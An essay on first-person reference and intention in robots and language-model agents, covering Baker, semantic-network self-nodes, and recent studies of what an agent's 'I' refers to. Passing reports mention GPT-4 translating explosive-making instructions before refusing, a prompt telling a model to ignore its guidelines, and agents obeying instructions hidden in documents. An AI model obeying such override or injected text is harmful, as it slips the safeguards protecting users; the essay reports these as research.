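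Davidson's analysis also covers less than Baker's premise, because it concerns only acting with an intention. It leaves out intentions not yet acted on, which Davidson later accepted as states in their own right. His analysis therefore doesn't show that one can *form* an intention without "I". It suggests that a being might act with an intention even if it never forms one in advance, in which case Baker's definition of an agent would be too narrow.

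The analysis also wouldn't automatically make robots agents. Davidson didn't think that even animals had beliefs. Berkich's example is the Mars rovers Spirit and Opportunity. Mission control gave them their destinations, but they mapped the ground and chose their own routes by comparing obstacles and slopes. Berkich claims only that the rovers formed intentions of the crudest sort, and he admits that someone would still have to show that a computer can have attitudes such as beliefs and desires.

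### The dog and the bone

Animals were already a difficulty for Baker's argument in 1981. She thought trained chimpanzees might recognise themselves in mirrors and so have a rudimentary self-consciousness. But she held that neither chimpanzees nor dogs can entertain propositions, and that they therefore can't form the thoughts that full agency requires. She still allowed that they do things intentionally, in the sense in which a dog can think without having thoughts. Yet she concluded that machines "cannot engage in intentional behavior of any kind". If a dog can behave intentionally without having the thought "I shall do A", a machine's inability to have that thought doesn't rule out every kind of intentional behaviour.

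Baker later accommodated the case of the dog by dividing the first-person perspective into two stages. In *Human Persons as Social Entities* (2014), she describes the rudimentary stage as a capacity for intentional behaviour that requires consciousness but no concepts. Human infants and many other mammals have it. At the robust stage, a person can conceive of herself as herself. This requires a self-concept, and Baker thinks that only someone who has learned a language, and who therefore belongs to a linguistic community, can have one. If a man had lived alone on an island all his life and called out "shark" whenever he saw a shark or a dolphin, nothing would determine whether he had mistaken the dolphins for sharks or was using one word for both animals.

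Berkich reports that Baker also distinguished minimal agency, which requires only the rudimentary stage, from rational and moral agency. He quotes her 2013 book on how a dog that has buried a bone might reason: "Want bone; bone is buried over there; so, dig over there." The dog doesn't have to think of herself, because she reasons from her own point of view and is automatically at the centre of her world. Her reasoning leads *her* to dig, although it contains neither "I" nor any name for her.

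This changes the premise that forming intentions requires a first-person perspective, which in 1981 meant the ability to think of oneself as oneself. If the dog's wanting the bone and digging for it counts as agency, then agency doesn't require this ability, and a computer could lack it and still act. But in 2014 Baker wrote that only persons deliberate, rank their goals and try to resolve conflicts among them. Jacob Berger (2015), in a review of her 2013 book *Naturalism and the First-Person Perspective*, explains that by then she also thought that recognising itself in a mirror wasn't enough to show that an animal had a robust first-person perspective.

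Berger doubts that even rational agency requires the robust stage. He cites experiments suggesting that people sometimes make better complex decisions through reasoning they are unaware of, and wonders whether rational agency needs more than attitudes with the right weights and connections. He calls the evidence controversial. At most it would show that people can decide well without reflecting on themselves at the time, and the people in such experiments can all reflect on themselves at other times. Berkich objects instead that Baker never explains how a minimal agent develops a robust perspective, though children do so without difficulty.

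### What is left for machines to lack

A Mars rover's route-finding can be put in the same form as the dog's reasoning: get to rock; rock is over there; so, drive over there. Baker would still deny that a rover without consciousness is a minimal agent, because she requires consciousness at the rudimentary stage. Her objection to machine agency at this level would therefore be about consciousness rather than "I", and the cases of Oedipus and J. Johnson would no longer support it.

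She also seems to have given up the idea that being made rather than born rules a thing out as an agent. Berkich quotes a 2008 paper in which she lists computer programs that reproduce and compete, batteries powered by bacteria, and engineered viruses that kill cancer cells, and predicts that the line between artefacts and natural objects will become increasingly fuzzy. *Re Technology and the Future of Persons*, a summary of another of her papers, attributes to her the view that a being with a first-person perspective may be biological, non-biological or a mixture of the two. This view is hard to reconcile with the claim that machines necessarily lack the perspective, unless "machine" just means something that works by deriving conclusions from third-person data. It doesn't, however, commit her to saying that a *program* could have one.

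Baker's later account of the evidence also seems more generous. In *Naturalism and the First-Person Perspective*, she calls the ability to express one's thoughts in sentences such as "I hope that I won't be late" conclusive evidence of a first-person perspective, by which she means the robust kind. In 1981 she had given a computer's use of "I" no weight. The two statements are consistent if a computer that prints the sentence has no hope to express. But then one has to decide whether the computer has thoughts before using its sentences as evidence, and Baker had granted for the sake of her 1981 argument that it has thoughts.

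The 1981 conclusion still holds only for particular kinds of action. Baker listed several things that a machine could not do if it had no intentions, among them lying, trying to avoid mistakes and making promises. Promising is the clearest case of an act that needs "I". Suppose the man on the sheep farm tells a neighbour, "J. Johnson will pay you back." He has predicted what someone he takes to be a stranger in the newspapers will do, and although he is J. Johnson, he hasn't promised anything. To promise, he must commit himself to paying, and he can't do that while he thinks of the payer only as J. Johnson. The same would be true of a computer that could think of itself only as Q.

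## Programs with a term for themselves

In the 1980s and 1990s, while philosophers argued over whether a computer could think of itself in the first person, AI researchers began giving programs a term for themselves. They had practical reasons. Their programs stored facts about people and robots, and a robot that stored a fact about itself only under its serial number couldn't always use that fact.

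### Robot 7 must recharge

Suppose ten robots in a warehouse run the same program. Each robot stores sentences, which its designers call beliefs, and rules for acting on them. One rule is "If self must recharge, drive to the nearest charger."

The warehouse computer detects a failing battery and sends all ten robots the message "Robot 7 must recharge." Every robot stores the message, but none of them heads for a charger. Even robot 7 goes on moving boxes, because the rule contains "self" and the message contains "robot 7". It sets off only when it can complete this inference:

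1. Robot 7 must recharge.
2. Robot 7 = self.
3. So self must recharge.

Line 2 is a linking belief. Robot 8 has "Robot 8 = self" instead, so it can't derive line 3 from the same message. If an engineer put robot 8's line into robot 7 by mistake, robot 7 would drive to the charger whenever robot 8 needed power.

The robots would have behaved the same way if the designers had used "G47" throughout instead of "self". The command to drive, like Robbie's motor commands, doesn't specify whose wheels should turn.

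The designers could also have written "If robot 7 must recharge, drive to the nearest charger" into robot 7 and a different rule into each of the others. But then a new robot given an unedited copy of robot 7's program would drive to a charger whenever robot 7 was low on power.

### One node for John

Programs that store other people's beliefs have a related problem. In 1982, Anthony Maida and Stuart Shapiro described a way of storing beliefs in a semantic network, a data structure in which nodes stand for things and propositions and labelled arrows connect them. They stored "John believes that he is rich" roughly as

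Believes(John, Rich(John))

In *Prolegomena to a Study of Hector-Neri Castañeda’s Influence on Artificial Intelligence*, Rapaport recalls reading an article about a network while he was retraining from philosopher to computer scientist. He knew Castañeda's work on quasi-indicators, and saw that the network used the same node for John and for John's idea of himself.

*Quasi-Indexical Reference in Propositional Semantic Networks* (Rapaport and Shapiro, 1984) describes an ambiguity in the network, which could mean either that John believes that he himself is rich or that John believes that John is rich. John could hold one belief without the other if he had forgotten his name. A program that stored both in the same way would move from one to the other without detecting that it had made an inference. In the paper's main example, John has just become editor of the magazine *Byte* but hasn't heard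 the news. He believes that the editor of *Byte* is rich and, after losing money on the stock market, that he himself is not. A program that has stored the fact of his appointment must not conclude that John believes that he himself is rich.

They corrected the network by adding a separate node, *m*, for John's idea of himself. An arrow labelled EGO marked the node, and the program stored two of John's beliefs:

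- Believes(John, Rich(*m*))
- Believes(John, Ego(*m*))

"Ego(*m*)" meant roughly "*m* is me". Rapaport, Shapiro and Wiebe showed in *Quasi-Indexicals and Knowledge Reports* (1997) that this worked for beliefs but failed for knowledge. They gave a program called Cassie the rule that whatever someone knows is true, and then typed "You are poor" and "John knows that he is rich." Cassie replied that it was rich. The program had stored John's knowledge as two propositions, that *m* is rich and that *m* is me. The rule made both true, so Cassie added them to its own beliefs, where "*m* is me" meant that *m* was Cassie.

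The new solution removed the EGO arrow and went back to one node for John, but this time the node had no name built into it. The program stored the fact that its bearer was called John separately:

- Name(*b*, "John")
- Believes(*b*, Rich(*b*))

If John believes that someone called John is rich, but may not realise that he is that person, the program creates another node for the person John has in mind. In this version, Cassie inferred "John is rich" from the same typed sentences. Rapaport and Shapiro had rejected this network structure in 1984, but it was ambiguous only when the node also served as a name.

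To let Cassie store beliefs about itself, Rapaport and colleagues also gave the program a pointer, outside the network, to the node that stood for Cassie. They already used a similar pointer for "now", which moved forward as Cassie read a story, but the "I" pointer stayed on the same node. The program used the word "I" when it put that node into English, so Cassie didn't need a separate belief identifying the node as itself. The first-person element therefore lay in how the program used a belief, much as Perry had located it in the believer's state rather than in what he believes.

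### Selfname, self and me

Other researchers put the first-person element into the notation. Andrew Haas (1993) treated beliefs as sentences stored in the believer, and gave every agent a "selfname", a constant that the agent uses to refer to itself. If John's selfname is *i*, he stores "I am smart" as smart(*i*). In Haas's analysis, "John thinks he is smart" means that John believes the sentence formed by putting his selfname in the blank in "smart(...)". The reporter's own selfname isn't used, so Cassie's mistake can't arise.

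In *Indexical Knowledge in Robot Plans*, Lespérance and Levesque (1990) wanted to state exactly what a robot must know to do something. Their logic has the terms *self*, for the agent whose situation is under discussion, and *now*, for the time. They describe a robot's knowledge by the possibilities it leaves open. Each possibility is a triple (*w*, *a*, *t*), which means that, for all the robot knows, the world is *w*, the robot is agent *a*, and the time is *t*. Linguists similarly use pairs of a person and a world to analyse reports such as "Ana intends to go home". Both approaches go back to Lewis.

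Their robot moves about a grid on which objects lie. They proved results about when it can get hold of an object by performing the action PICKUP:

- If the robot knows that it is holding nothing and that there is an object where it is, it can do so. It need not know its own coordinates.
- If it knows only that there is an object at certain coordinates, it may be unable to do so even when it is standing there, because it may not know that those coordinates are its own.
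- If the robot is *a*, and knows only that there is an object where *a* is, it may again be unable to do so, because it may not know that it is *a*.

The last result is the formal counterpart of robot 7's failure to recharge. Lespérance and Levesque used it to argue against an earlier theory by Robert Moore, which required an agent to know of a particular individual, who was in fact the agent, that the action would succeed. The result also counts against Berkich's suggestion that a machine could act on a belief about itself no matter how it thought of itself.

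A robot can sometimes use perception to work out its own position on a map. Suppose the map shows that the only cube on the grid is at a certain position. If the robot senses a cube on its own square, it can infer that it is at that position and then use the map to find its way elsewhere.

Adam Grove (1995) introduced two devices into a logic of knowledge, a name *I* with which an agent refers to itself and a symbol *me* for the agent from whose viewpoint a situation is considered. One of his axioms says that if John knows that he himself is rich, then John is rich. It gets this result by replacing *me* with a term for John. (The published version had the replacement the wrong way round, as Grove confirmed to Rapaport.)

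Rapaport and colleagues objected that on Grove's theory, a hearer comes to believe only an altered copy of what John knows. In their own network, the hearer believes the very same item, so Cassie can say that it believes the same thing as John. But there are two ways of believing the same thing as John. If John believes that he himself is rich, Mary can agree with him about John by believing that John is rich, or she can have the same belief in Lewis's sense by believing that she herself is rich. Grove's *me* captures the second similarity better.

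They also doubted whether Lespérance and Levesque could state the rule that knowledge is true, because in "if John knows that *self* is rich, then *self* is rich", the final *self* no longer seems to refer to John. The 1990 logic handles this with an operator, By, which evaluates a whole sentence from a named agent's position. "By John: *self* knows that *self* is rich" implies "By John: *self* is rich", which means only that John is rich.

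Haas's selfname is a symbol inside the agent, while Lespérance and Levesque's *self* is a term in the language a theorist uses to describe the agent. They could correctly say that a robot knows there is an object where it itself is, even if nothing in the robot's memory stood for the robot.

### Planning and other people's actions

A planning program works out which actions would achieve a goal, so its designers had to decide what it could intend. Some of them took the answer from Castañeda. Thorne McCarty (1983) borrowed Castañeda's distinction between propositions and practitions for programs that reason about legal permissions and obligations. However, McCarty's "actions" were changes from one state of the world to another, whereas a practition always specifies who is to act.

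Martha Pollack (1991) kept the restriction to the agent's own actions. She was studying how an agent can save effort by making one action serve two purposes. Suppose an agent is going out anyway, expects to pass a cash machine, and decides to withdraw some money. She had only expected to pass the machine, but now she intends to. In another case, she expects a colleague called Steve to pass her office before noon, and decides to borrow lunch money from him. This plan depends on Steve's passing the office just as much as the first depends on her passing the machine, but Pollack says the agent can't form an intention whose object is Steve's action. She cites Castañeda's view that intentions are first-person attitudes.

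The difference between intending something and expecting it affects how a planning program should respond when something goes wrong. If roadworks block the route to the cash machine, a program that intends to pass the machine should look for another route. If Steve goes home early, a program that only expected him to come by should look for another source of money, not try to make him come. Pollack thought she was unlikely to form an intention to *ensure* that Steve came by. Babb would interpret any apparent intention about somebody else as an intention of this kind.

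Joint plans make the restriction harder to keep. If two robots are to carry a table, each can intend to lift its own end, but the plan also depends on the other robot lifting the other end. Pollack told Rapaport in 1995 that Barbara Grosz and Candace Sidner had worked hard to keep intentions first-personal in their model of joint plans. Grosz confirmed this but said she had not read Castañeda; discussions with Bratman, and perhaps other philosophers at Stanford, had convinced her.

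The best-known definition of intention from this period comes from Cohen and Levesque, in *Intention is choice with commitment*, who offered their principles both as specifications for artificial agents and as an approximate theory of human action. They built intention out of belief and goals. An agent *x* has a persistent goal that *p* if

- *x* has the goal that *p* be true later, and believes that *p* is not true now; and
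- *x* will not give up this goal before coming to believe that *p* is true or that *p* will never be true.

They then defined intending to do an action *a* as follows:

INTEND(*x*, *a*) = P-GOAL(*x*, DONE(*x*, BEL(*x*, HAPPENS(*a*))?; *a*))

In words, *x* has the persistent goal of having done *a*, starting from a state in which *x* believed that *a* was about to happen. The belief clause prevents *x* from fulfilling the intention by doing *a* without realising it.

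The agent appears three times on the right of the equation: as the one who has the goal, the one who is to do *a*, and the one who is to have the belief. So Ana can't carry out her intention to go home by sending Femi home. But the equation uses the same letter in each place, and nothing requires *x* to think of *x* as itself. Cohen and Levesque model beliefs and goals by the courses of events they leave open, with no component for who the agent might be. J. Johnson, who didn't know that he was J. Johnson, could have the persistent goal that J. Johnson go home knowingly. On this definition, he would then intend to go home while still pinning up notices about someone he took to be a stranger. The letter *x* stands both for the agent and for the agent's idea of itself, as "John" did in Maida and Shapiro's network.

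Lespérance and Levesque's triples would remove the problem, since they allow for an agent's ignorance about who it is. An engineer whose robots never lose track of who they are may not need to adopt them.

### Which agents need "I"

John Pollock, a philosopher who built an artificial reasoner called OSCAR, tried to specify which agents need a term for themselves. In *So You Think You Exist?*, he and Ismael approach the question as designers. They assume that an agent adopts goals, works out how to achieve them, and acts on the result, and they ask what symbols it needs to do this.

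A program that reasons its way through a game of chess would hardly need words like "my" or "now". It knows of only one board, so it doesn't need a term to pick out its own, and it can record the position as "The position is *B*" without a word for the present moment. An agent that watches a room through fixed cameras doesn't need "here" either. People need "here" because their eyes move with them and show them where things are only in relation to where they are looking from.

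Ismael and Pollock find several uses for "I". Many of an agent's goals concern itself, such as relieving its own hunger. If a robot never left a familiar environment, its designer might express these goals with a description such as "the first type 17 robot constructed". But in an unpredictable environment, no description is certain to keep fitting the robot. The agent must also learn what it can do, so it must distinguish what it is trying to do from what merely happens to it. And to learn from past attempts, it must remember them as its own. It can't infer that they were its own from memories that only describe somebody making them.

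They illustrate the argument with a robot spread around a room. Its cameras hang in the corners, its computer is in a box on the ceiling, and its hands move around the floor on electric carts. The robot finds out which hands it controls by comparing the movements it senses in its hands with the movements it sees. It can then learn to relieve its "hunger" by backing its hands up to a wall socket. It needs "I" to reason about this, although it may never need to ask where it is.

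The argument shows that a flexible agent needs some way of referring to itself that isn't a description, such as an indexical or Millikan's self-name. But an agent doesn't always need a term for itself. If it can sense only one hunger, the goal "less hunger" needs no term for whose hunger it is, just as the chess program needs no term for whose board it is playing on. Nor does "pressing the lever brings food" need a term for who presses it if the agent records only its own attempts. Once it also watches other agents pressing levers, some of which it can't reach, it has to mark which attempts were its own.

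Ismael and Pollock suggest that "I" could function without referring to anything. Someone who builds a robot puts in plastic, silicon and a symbol, and needn't add anything for the symbol to stand for. They also argue that it can't stand for the robot's body. For example, a creature with eyes on long stalks might locate itself at a point in front of its head where there is only air. They call the view that there are no selves "nolipsism", but stop short of accepting it because nobody can rationally conclude "I do not exist".

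One can reply that the creature is wrong about where it is. Noonan's rule that "I" refers to whoever uses it would make robot 7's "self" refer to robot 7, whatever its program stores about its location. Ismael and Pollock could answer that the rule leaves open whether the user is the whole machine, its computer or the running program. They give the example of the pointer on a satellite navigation device, which works equally well whether we take it to stand for the device or its location.

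### Control and self-consciousness

Robot 7's "self" behaves like "I" in one important respect: a belief about self can lead the robot to act without the linking belief that it is robot 7, which a belief about robot 7 would need. Baker, whose third premise was that machines lack a first-person perspective, would say that this similarity concerns only how the symbol affects the robot's movements.

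In a 1989 paper that discusses artificial intelligence, Castañeda distinguished two elements of referring to oneself as oneself. The first is that the person referred to is the person referring. The second is referring to something *as* oneself, which he called "the peculiar core of self-consciousness". Robot 7 refers to itself even when it uses its name, as in "Robot 7 must recharge". Whether it refers to itself *as* itself in "Self must recharge" depends on whether "as oneself" means anything more than the role that "self" plays in its program.

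A term for oneself does seem to mean more in human beings. If the man on the sheep farm discovers that he is J. Johnson, he may buy a ticket to New York, but he may also feel ashamed of his former life, wonder whether his family will know him, and keep a promise that J. Johnson once made. All of these depend on the same first-person thought, whereas robot 7 uses "self" in one rule about batteries. Robot 7 therefore has very little of what Johnson has, but a larger program could use the term in many more rules and might have more of it.

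Cassie differs from robot 7 in the opposite direction. Rapaport and colleagues wanted it to be able to hold beliefs about its own beliefs, including false ones. It might store "I believe that *P*" without believing *P*, and its failure to act on *P* would show this. That is closer to Baker's ability to conceive of one's thoughts as one's own. But Cassie had no body to move. Its "I" affected what it inferred and printed, but when it printed that it understood that it was poor, it could do nothing about being poor.

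Later researchers tried to connect the two. In *The roots of self-awareness*, Anderson and Perlis hold that a symbol must have certain motivational properties to represent the self, and that perceiving one's own body is central to self-awareness. In *Reasoning with Grounded Self-Symbols for Human-Robot Interaction*, Brody, Barham and colleagues (2016) proposed connecting a robot's symbol for itself to a counterpart of efference copy, the copy of a motor command that a nervous system keeps and compares with sensory feedback. A robot with this mechanism could recognise an arm as its own because the arm moved as the robot had commanded.

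A simple controller, such as the low-battery rule that counted against Baker's argument, doesn't need a term for itself. *Now*, a paper on indexicals in artificial intelligence, extends this approach to agents that reason. It accepts that rational action requires indexicality, but locates it in how reasoning and acting interact rather than in the language of the agent's beliefs. Cassie's pointer, which lies outside Cassie's beliefs, is a step in that direction.

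The low-battery rule can't handle the message "Robot 7 must recharge", which identifies a robot by number. An engineer could fit each robot with a receiver that ignores messages about other robots and turns a message about its own robot into a low-battery signal. No stored belief would then contain "self", because the receiver would serve the same function as "Robot 7 = self". But suppose robot 7 has to store a charging schedule for all ten robots, revise it when one breaks down, and go to the charger when its own turn comes. The receiver can't discard the other robots' entries, so the program needs some way of marking which entry is its own.

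## Whether language-model agents have first-person intentions

Robot 7 needed "self" because its designers had written rules containing that word, but the software agents of 2025 and 2026 print "I" without anyone having written such rules. Each is built around a large language model, a program trained on an enormous body of text to predict the next word or piece of a word. A surrounding program, the harness, passes the model a user's request and carries out the commands the model prints, such as those to search a mailbox or send a file. It then adds the results to the text that the model continues. If Ana asks such an agent for a sales report, it may print "I will check the figures and send the report", and then do both.

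### Where the "I" comes from

People's letters, novels and emails are full of sentences that begin "I will", so a program that continues human text will print them whether or not it intends anything. First-person pronouns are so common in chatbots' output that *Multi-turn Evaluation of Anthropomorphic Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2025) omits them from some charts to keep them from hiding rarer kinds of human-like behaviour.

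Developers train these models in two phases. In pretraining, the model learns to predict text from books, web pages and other sources. Developers then train it on a much smaller collection of dialogues in which an assistant answers a user, and adjust it towards the answers people prefer. In *Who Put the I in AI?*, Šekrst (2026) investigated when models start to describe themselves as AIs, using two families of small models, Pythia and OLMo 2, whose developers have published versions saved at many points in training. The phrase "as an AI language model" never occurs in Pythia's pretraining text. It occurs about 0.28 times per billion words or word pieces in a close substitute for OLMo 2's pretraining text, and over 2,000 times per billion in the example dialogues for OLMo 2.

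At the end of pretraining, OLMo 2 produced 17 passages that mentioned an AI in the third person, as in "the chatbot replied", for every one in which an AI spoke of itself as "I". After the remaining training, first-person passages were nearly twice as common as third-person ones. Šekrst compares this to a novelist switching from the third person to the first, which changes the narrator's position but doesn't turn the novelist into the character.

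Children also learn "I" from other people, so the word's origin doesn't settle what it does now. An agent's "I will" also differs in one respect from "Don't drink me" on Baker's bottle of poison, because what the model prints stays in the text it works from. "I will send the report" can therefore help to produce the command that sends it, but "The report goes out next" might do so just as well. To find out whether the first person contributes anything, we need a case like Ana's in the hall, where a description fits the right agent but may not get it to act.

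### What "I" might refer to

On Noonan's rule, "I" refers to whoever uses it, but with a language model it isn't obvious who or what that is. Training produces a set of weights, the numbers that determine how the model continues a text. A company can run many copies from the same weights at once, each in conversation with a different person. *Palatable Conceptions of Disembodied Being* (2025) lists several things that "I" might refer to:

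- the model, meaning its design and its weights
- the running process that printed the word, including all the copies it is running for different users
- only the copy that is serving one user
- the model together with the stored state of one particular conversation

Suppose Ana's assistant and Ben's run on the same weights. Ben's assistant has sent a report this morning, and Ana's writes, "I haven't sent any reports today." The sentence is false if "I" refers to the model or to a process that serves them both, and true if it refers to the copy serving Ana or to her conversation. The conversation can also outlast the copy. If Ana closes her laptop and resumes the conversation the next day on another machine, the copy that undertook to send her report may no longer be running.

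Other sentences make more sense if "I" refers to the weights. "I was trained on text in forty languages" can hardly be about a conversation that began five minutes ago. Perhaps what "I" refers to varies from sentence to sentence, much as people who say "I'm parked round the corner" are talking about their cars.

"I" might also refer to a character. *Analyzing the Ethical Logic of Eight Large Language Models* (2025) describes models answering moral dilemmas by explaining what "I" would decide. It interprets these answers as role-play and reports that models can give "I" different referents, with different interests, from case to case. On this view, "I will send the report" resembles an actor's line. But a character can't send a real report, so if the report arrives, something outside the fiction sent it and needed to register whose job that was.

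Developers can also train a model to give a particular answer about what "I" refers to. *The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models* (2026) describes training models to identify "I" with their weights, a single instance, their model family, a goal or their preferences, to see whether this changes how they behave. Such training doesn't settle what "I" refers to, since developers could also train a model to print "I am de Gaulle". It could still have practical effects. For example, a copy that counted everything done by the same weights as its own work might not send Ana's report because another copy had already sent Ben's.

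### A note for five copies

Suppose five copies of one model work on a company's accounts. They have the same weights and the same general instructions, and they all read a shared file containing this note:

"The agent assigned to task 14 will send the report."

Copy 3 has task 14, but nothing in the note distinguishes copy 3 from the others. If the copies have no other information, any difference in what they do will be due to chance. They may send five reports, or they may all wait for another copy to send one.

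Adding "Copy 3 is assigned to task 14" to the file lets all five copies work out that copy 3 will send the report, but none can work out that *it* will. Engineers who start several copies from the same text come close to creating the situation Torre and Weber imagined, in which two people have the same objective information.

Writing "You are copy 3" in the shared file would make things worse, because all five copies would read it. The harness has to put that line into copy 3's text alone. Copy 3 can then complete the inference:

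- The agent assigned to task 14 will send the report.
- Copy 3 is assigned to task 14.
- I am copy 3.
- So I will send the report.

"I am copy 3" is a linking belief, or at least functions as one, as "Robot 7 = self" did for robot 7.

Copy 3 might also find out which copy it is by running a command that prints the number of whichever copy runs it. All five copies can run the same command, but each gets a different answer. The command works like the echo that Prosser's creature uses, since it doesn't have to name the copy that runs it. Copy 3 must still treat "3" as the answer to "Which copy am I?" and not as one more fact about the company.

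The harness could send the instruction "Send the report" to copy 3 alone, much as robot 7's receiver could deal with its battery. Cappelen and Dever could then explain what copy 3 does without mentioning a first-person belief. But if someone later writes in the shared file that agents with even-numbered tasks should stop work, copy 3 has to connect that description with itself, and the earlier instruction doesn't specify how.

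Copying also creates a problem that people don't have. If the harness duplicates copy 3 halfway through its work to try two approaches, both duplicates inherit the line "I am copy 3" and both send the report. They need something new to tell them apart. A similar problem arises if the harness replaces a long conversation with a summary such as "Copy 3 has agreed to send the report" without identifying which copy is reading it.

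For this task, "I" has to stand for a copy or a conversation. If it stood for the weights, "I am assigned to task 14" would be equally true whether copy 3 or copy 4 wrote it, and neither copy could use it to decide whether to send the report.

### A definition of intention without "I"

One can know what copy 3 needs to send the report and still doubt that it intends to send it. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) proposes a definition of intention that can be applied to programs by observing their behaviour. An agent intends an outcome, on this definition, if it would lose its reason for acting as it does once something else guaranteed that outcome. In one of the paper's examples, Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money and destroys Alice's car in the process. He would no longer want to start the fire if he were sure to get the money anyway, but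 he would still want to if the car were sure to be destroyed anyway. So he intends to get the money, but not to destroy the car.

To make this precise, they represent the situation by a causal model M, which records what depends on what. Γ(M) is the policy, or way of acting, that the system adopts in that situation. We then choose a set of outcomes Y and a set of circumstances W, and fix the outcomes so that in W they turn out as they would have under the original policy, whatever the system now does. The system intends the outcomes if

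Γ(M) ≠ Γ(M with Y fixed in W)

That is, the agent acts differently once the outcomes are certain. Y and W must be no larger than this requires, which excludes side effects such as the loss of Alice's car.

Ward and colleagues also define intention in terms of the agent's own beliefs and goals. If π is the agent's policy and U is how well things go by its own standards, there must be an alternative policy π̂ such that

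E(U, following π) ≤ E(U, following π̂ with Y fixed in W)

E is the expected value. If the outcomes were guaranteed, the alternative would serve the agent at least as well. The two definitions agree for a system that always does the best it can, however its situation changes, and that changes its policy only when it gains by it.

One of their tests used GPT-4, a language model OpenAI released in 2023. A user wrote that he thought he was having a heart attack and asked whether to chew aspirin. GPT-4 told him to call the emergency number and not to treat himself. When the researchers added that an ambulance was already on the way, GPT-4 advised him to chew an aspirin if he wasn't allergic to it. They took this change as evidence that GPT-4 had intended to get him to seek medical help.

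Another of their examples shows that such a test can easily mislead, because a sentence added to guarantee an outcome can have other effects. GPT-4 translated French instructions for making an explosive into English, but refused when the user added that he already knew how to make it and named the explosive. Taken literally, the result means that GPT-4 had intended to teach him. Ward and colleagues suggest instead that GPT-4 may not have identified the explosive at first, or that naming it changed the balance between being helpful and avoiding harm.

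The behavioural definition also applies to a very wide range of systems, as they acknowledge. Under this definition, a thermostat would intend the room to be warm, because it turns the heating off when sunshine has already warmed the room. They think the definition becomes more appropriate the more closely a system resembles a rational agent.

Neither formula contains a term for how the agent thinks of itself. Ana was looking for the only person in the hall, and she would have stopped looking if someone had guaranteed that the hall would be empty by six. The definition implies that she intended the hall to be empty, whether or not she knew that she was that person. Such an intention is much like a worldly intention.

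The version of the definition based on the agent's beliefs can distinguish two ways of thinking of one person. Ward and colleagues discuss Louis, who is driving to his uncle's house to kill him when he accidentally runs over a pedestrian, who turns out to be his uncle. The causal model of Louis's beliefs has separate variables for his uncle and the pedestrian, so the definition correctly implies that he didn't intend to kill the pedestrian. A model of J. Johnson's beliefs could also have separate variables for J. Johnson and the man on the sheep farm. But nothing in the model would identify the man on the farm as the person who holds these beliefs.

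One could reply that the decision in the model identifies the agent. Ward and colleagues allow only one decision in each model, which belongs to the agent, and leave models with several decisions for later work. But the five copies make five decisions, and copy 3 has to act on the right one. The definition allows only one decision, so it assumes a situation in which the difficulty about the shared note can't arise.

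Later authors have treated the definition as one proposal among several. *Towards Responsible AI* (2025) lists it among recent formal accounts, reports that there is still no agreed definition, and notes that Shoham and Leyton-Brown's textbook on multi-agent systems called the search for one "the road to hell". *Intentionality is a Design Decision* (2026), which is about measuring "functional intentionality" so that people can hold AI systems to account, also cites the definition. *Model-Free RL Agents Demonstrate System 1-Like Intentionality* (2025) starts instead from Duff's account of intention in criminal law. According to Duff, someone acts with the intention of bringing about a result if they want it, believe that the action might bring it about, and act because of that belief. This doesn't require planning, so even a program that has only learned by trial and error which moves earn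 a reward might qualify. The paper concedes that this may stretch the word "belief" too far.

### Whether models recognise their own messages

An agent that rereads its own records must distinguish its own writing from other people's. Otherwise it may obey an instruction hidden in a document as if its user had given it. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Where Is the "Self" of a Large Language Model?*, tested this ability in 25 models with published weights. They presented each of a set of short, neutral descriptions as a message from the assistant (the model's own role), the user, or the system that sets the rules, changing only the label and its formatting. Then they asked, "Who wrote the message before this question?"

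The model Qwen3.8-27B answered "you", meaning the AI assistant, with probability 0.77 when the message carried the assistant's label and at most 0.07 when it didn't. Seven of the 25 models recognised their own messages, by a fairly low standard. A model passed if the rate at which it attributed messages to itself was at least 10 percentage points higher for messages with its own label than for any others.

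Li and colleagues also examined the models' internal states. In 13 models, messages labelled as the assistant's produced states distinct from those for user and system messages, which were much closer to each other. They call this difference a "self-index". All seven models that recognised their own messages had it. The 12 models without a self-index didn't recognise their own messages, though models of this kind use "I" as fluently as the rest.

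To test whether the self-index produced the recognition, the researchers altered it in six of the seven models, one of which they tested in two modes. When they replaced it in the model's own messages with the corresponding values for a user message, the rate of "you" answers fell to 0.07 or less. When they added it to a user's message, every model became more likely to claim the message, though in one case only slightly. The models could still multiply and report the last number in the message.

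They also used a guessing game in which nobody asked who had written anything. The writer of a message announced having chosen a secret number. The model was supposed to reply "Go ahead" if the message was its own, and to guess if it was the user's. The unaltered model played well enough to be tested in five of the seven set-ups. Altering the self-index changed which part the model played, in the predicted direction. The self-index therefore affects what a model does as well as what it prints about itself.

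The models had not written the messages labelled as their own, so the experiment tests whether a model recognises the role that a label assigns. Even a small change in formatting could affect the results. The format for Qwen3.8-27B puts an empty space for reasoning before the assistant's messages. Removing this space lowered the probability of "you" from 0.79 to 0.10, although the model still claimed 63 per cent of the messages labelled as its own if it could reason in writing before answering.

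This also bears on what "I" refers to. If the harness gave copy 3 a message from copy 2 as a user's message, copy 3 would probably treat it as someone else's, although the same weights had produced it. Copy 3 would probably treat the message as its own if the harness inserted it under the assistant's label. These models recognise a place in a conversation, which could help an agent keep track of what it has undertaken to do but wouldn't be enough for copy 3 to work out that it has task 14.

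Šekrst ran experiments on how models describe themselves. She asked the finished version of OLMo 2 whether it was conscious, and it denied this in 23 of 25 attempts. When she told it to ignore its guidelines and answer plainly, it claimed to be conscious in 19 of 25. When she asked it to write a diary entry as itself, it described a human day in 24 of 25 attempts, with walks by a river and a jog in the park. Šekrst argues that a first-person report is evidence about a system only if "I" refers to that system and the report depends on the state it describes. She cites Perry's shopper to support the first condition.

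A model's changing answers show that it has no steady description of itself to report but, as Šekrst accepts, they don't show that its "I" fails to refer. A man who says he is Danish on Monday and Swedish on Tuesday is still talking about himself. The models tested had at most 1.4 billion weights, far fewer than the leading commercial systems, and the questions were about consciousness, not plans.

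### Keeping to a goal

*The Phantom Agent*, a 2026 legal article by Gervais and Nay, provides evidence about plans. It reports an experiment in which an AI agent had to build a small web server with a login system while the researchers kept creating obstacles, such as removing software it needed, blocking its access to files and corrupting its settings. In 50 trials the agent sometimes gave up, but it never replaced the goal with a different one, and it hardly ever just repeated a command that had failed. It succeeded more often when all the obstacles occurred together than when there were few, apparently because it had to abandon its first approach and try something new.

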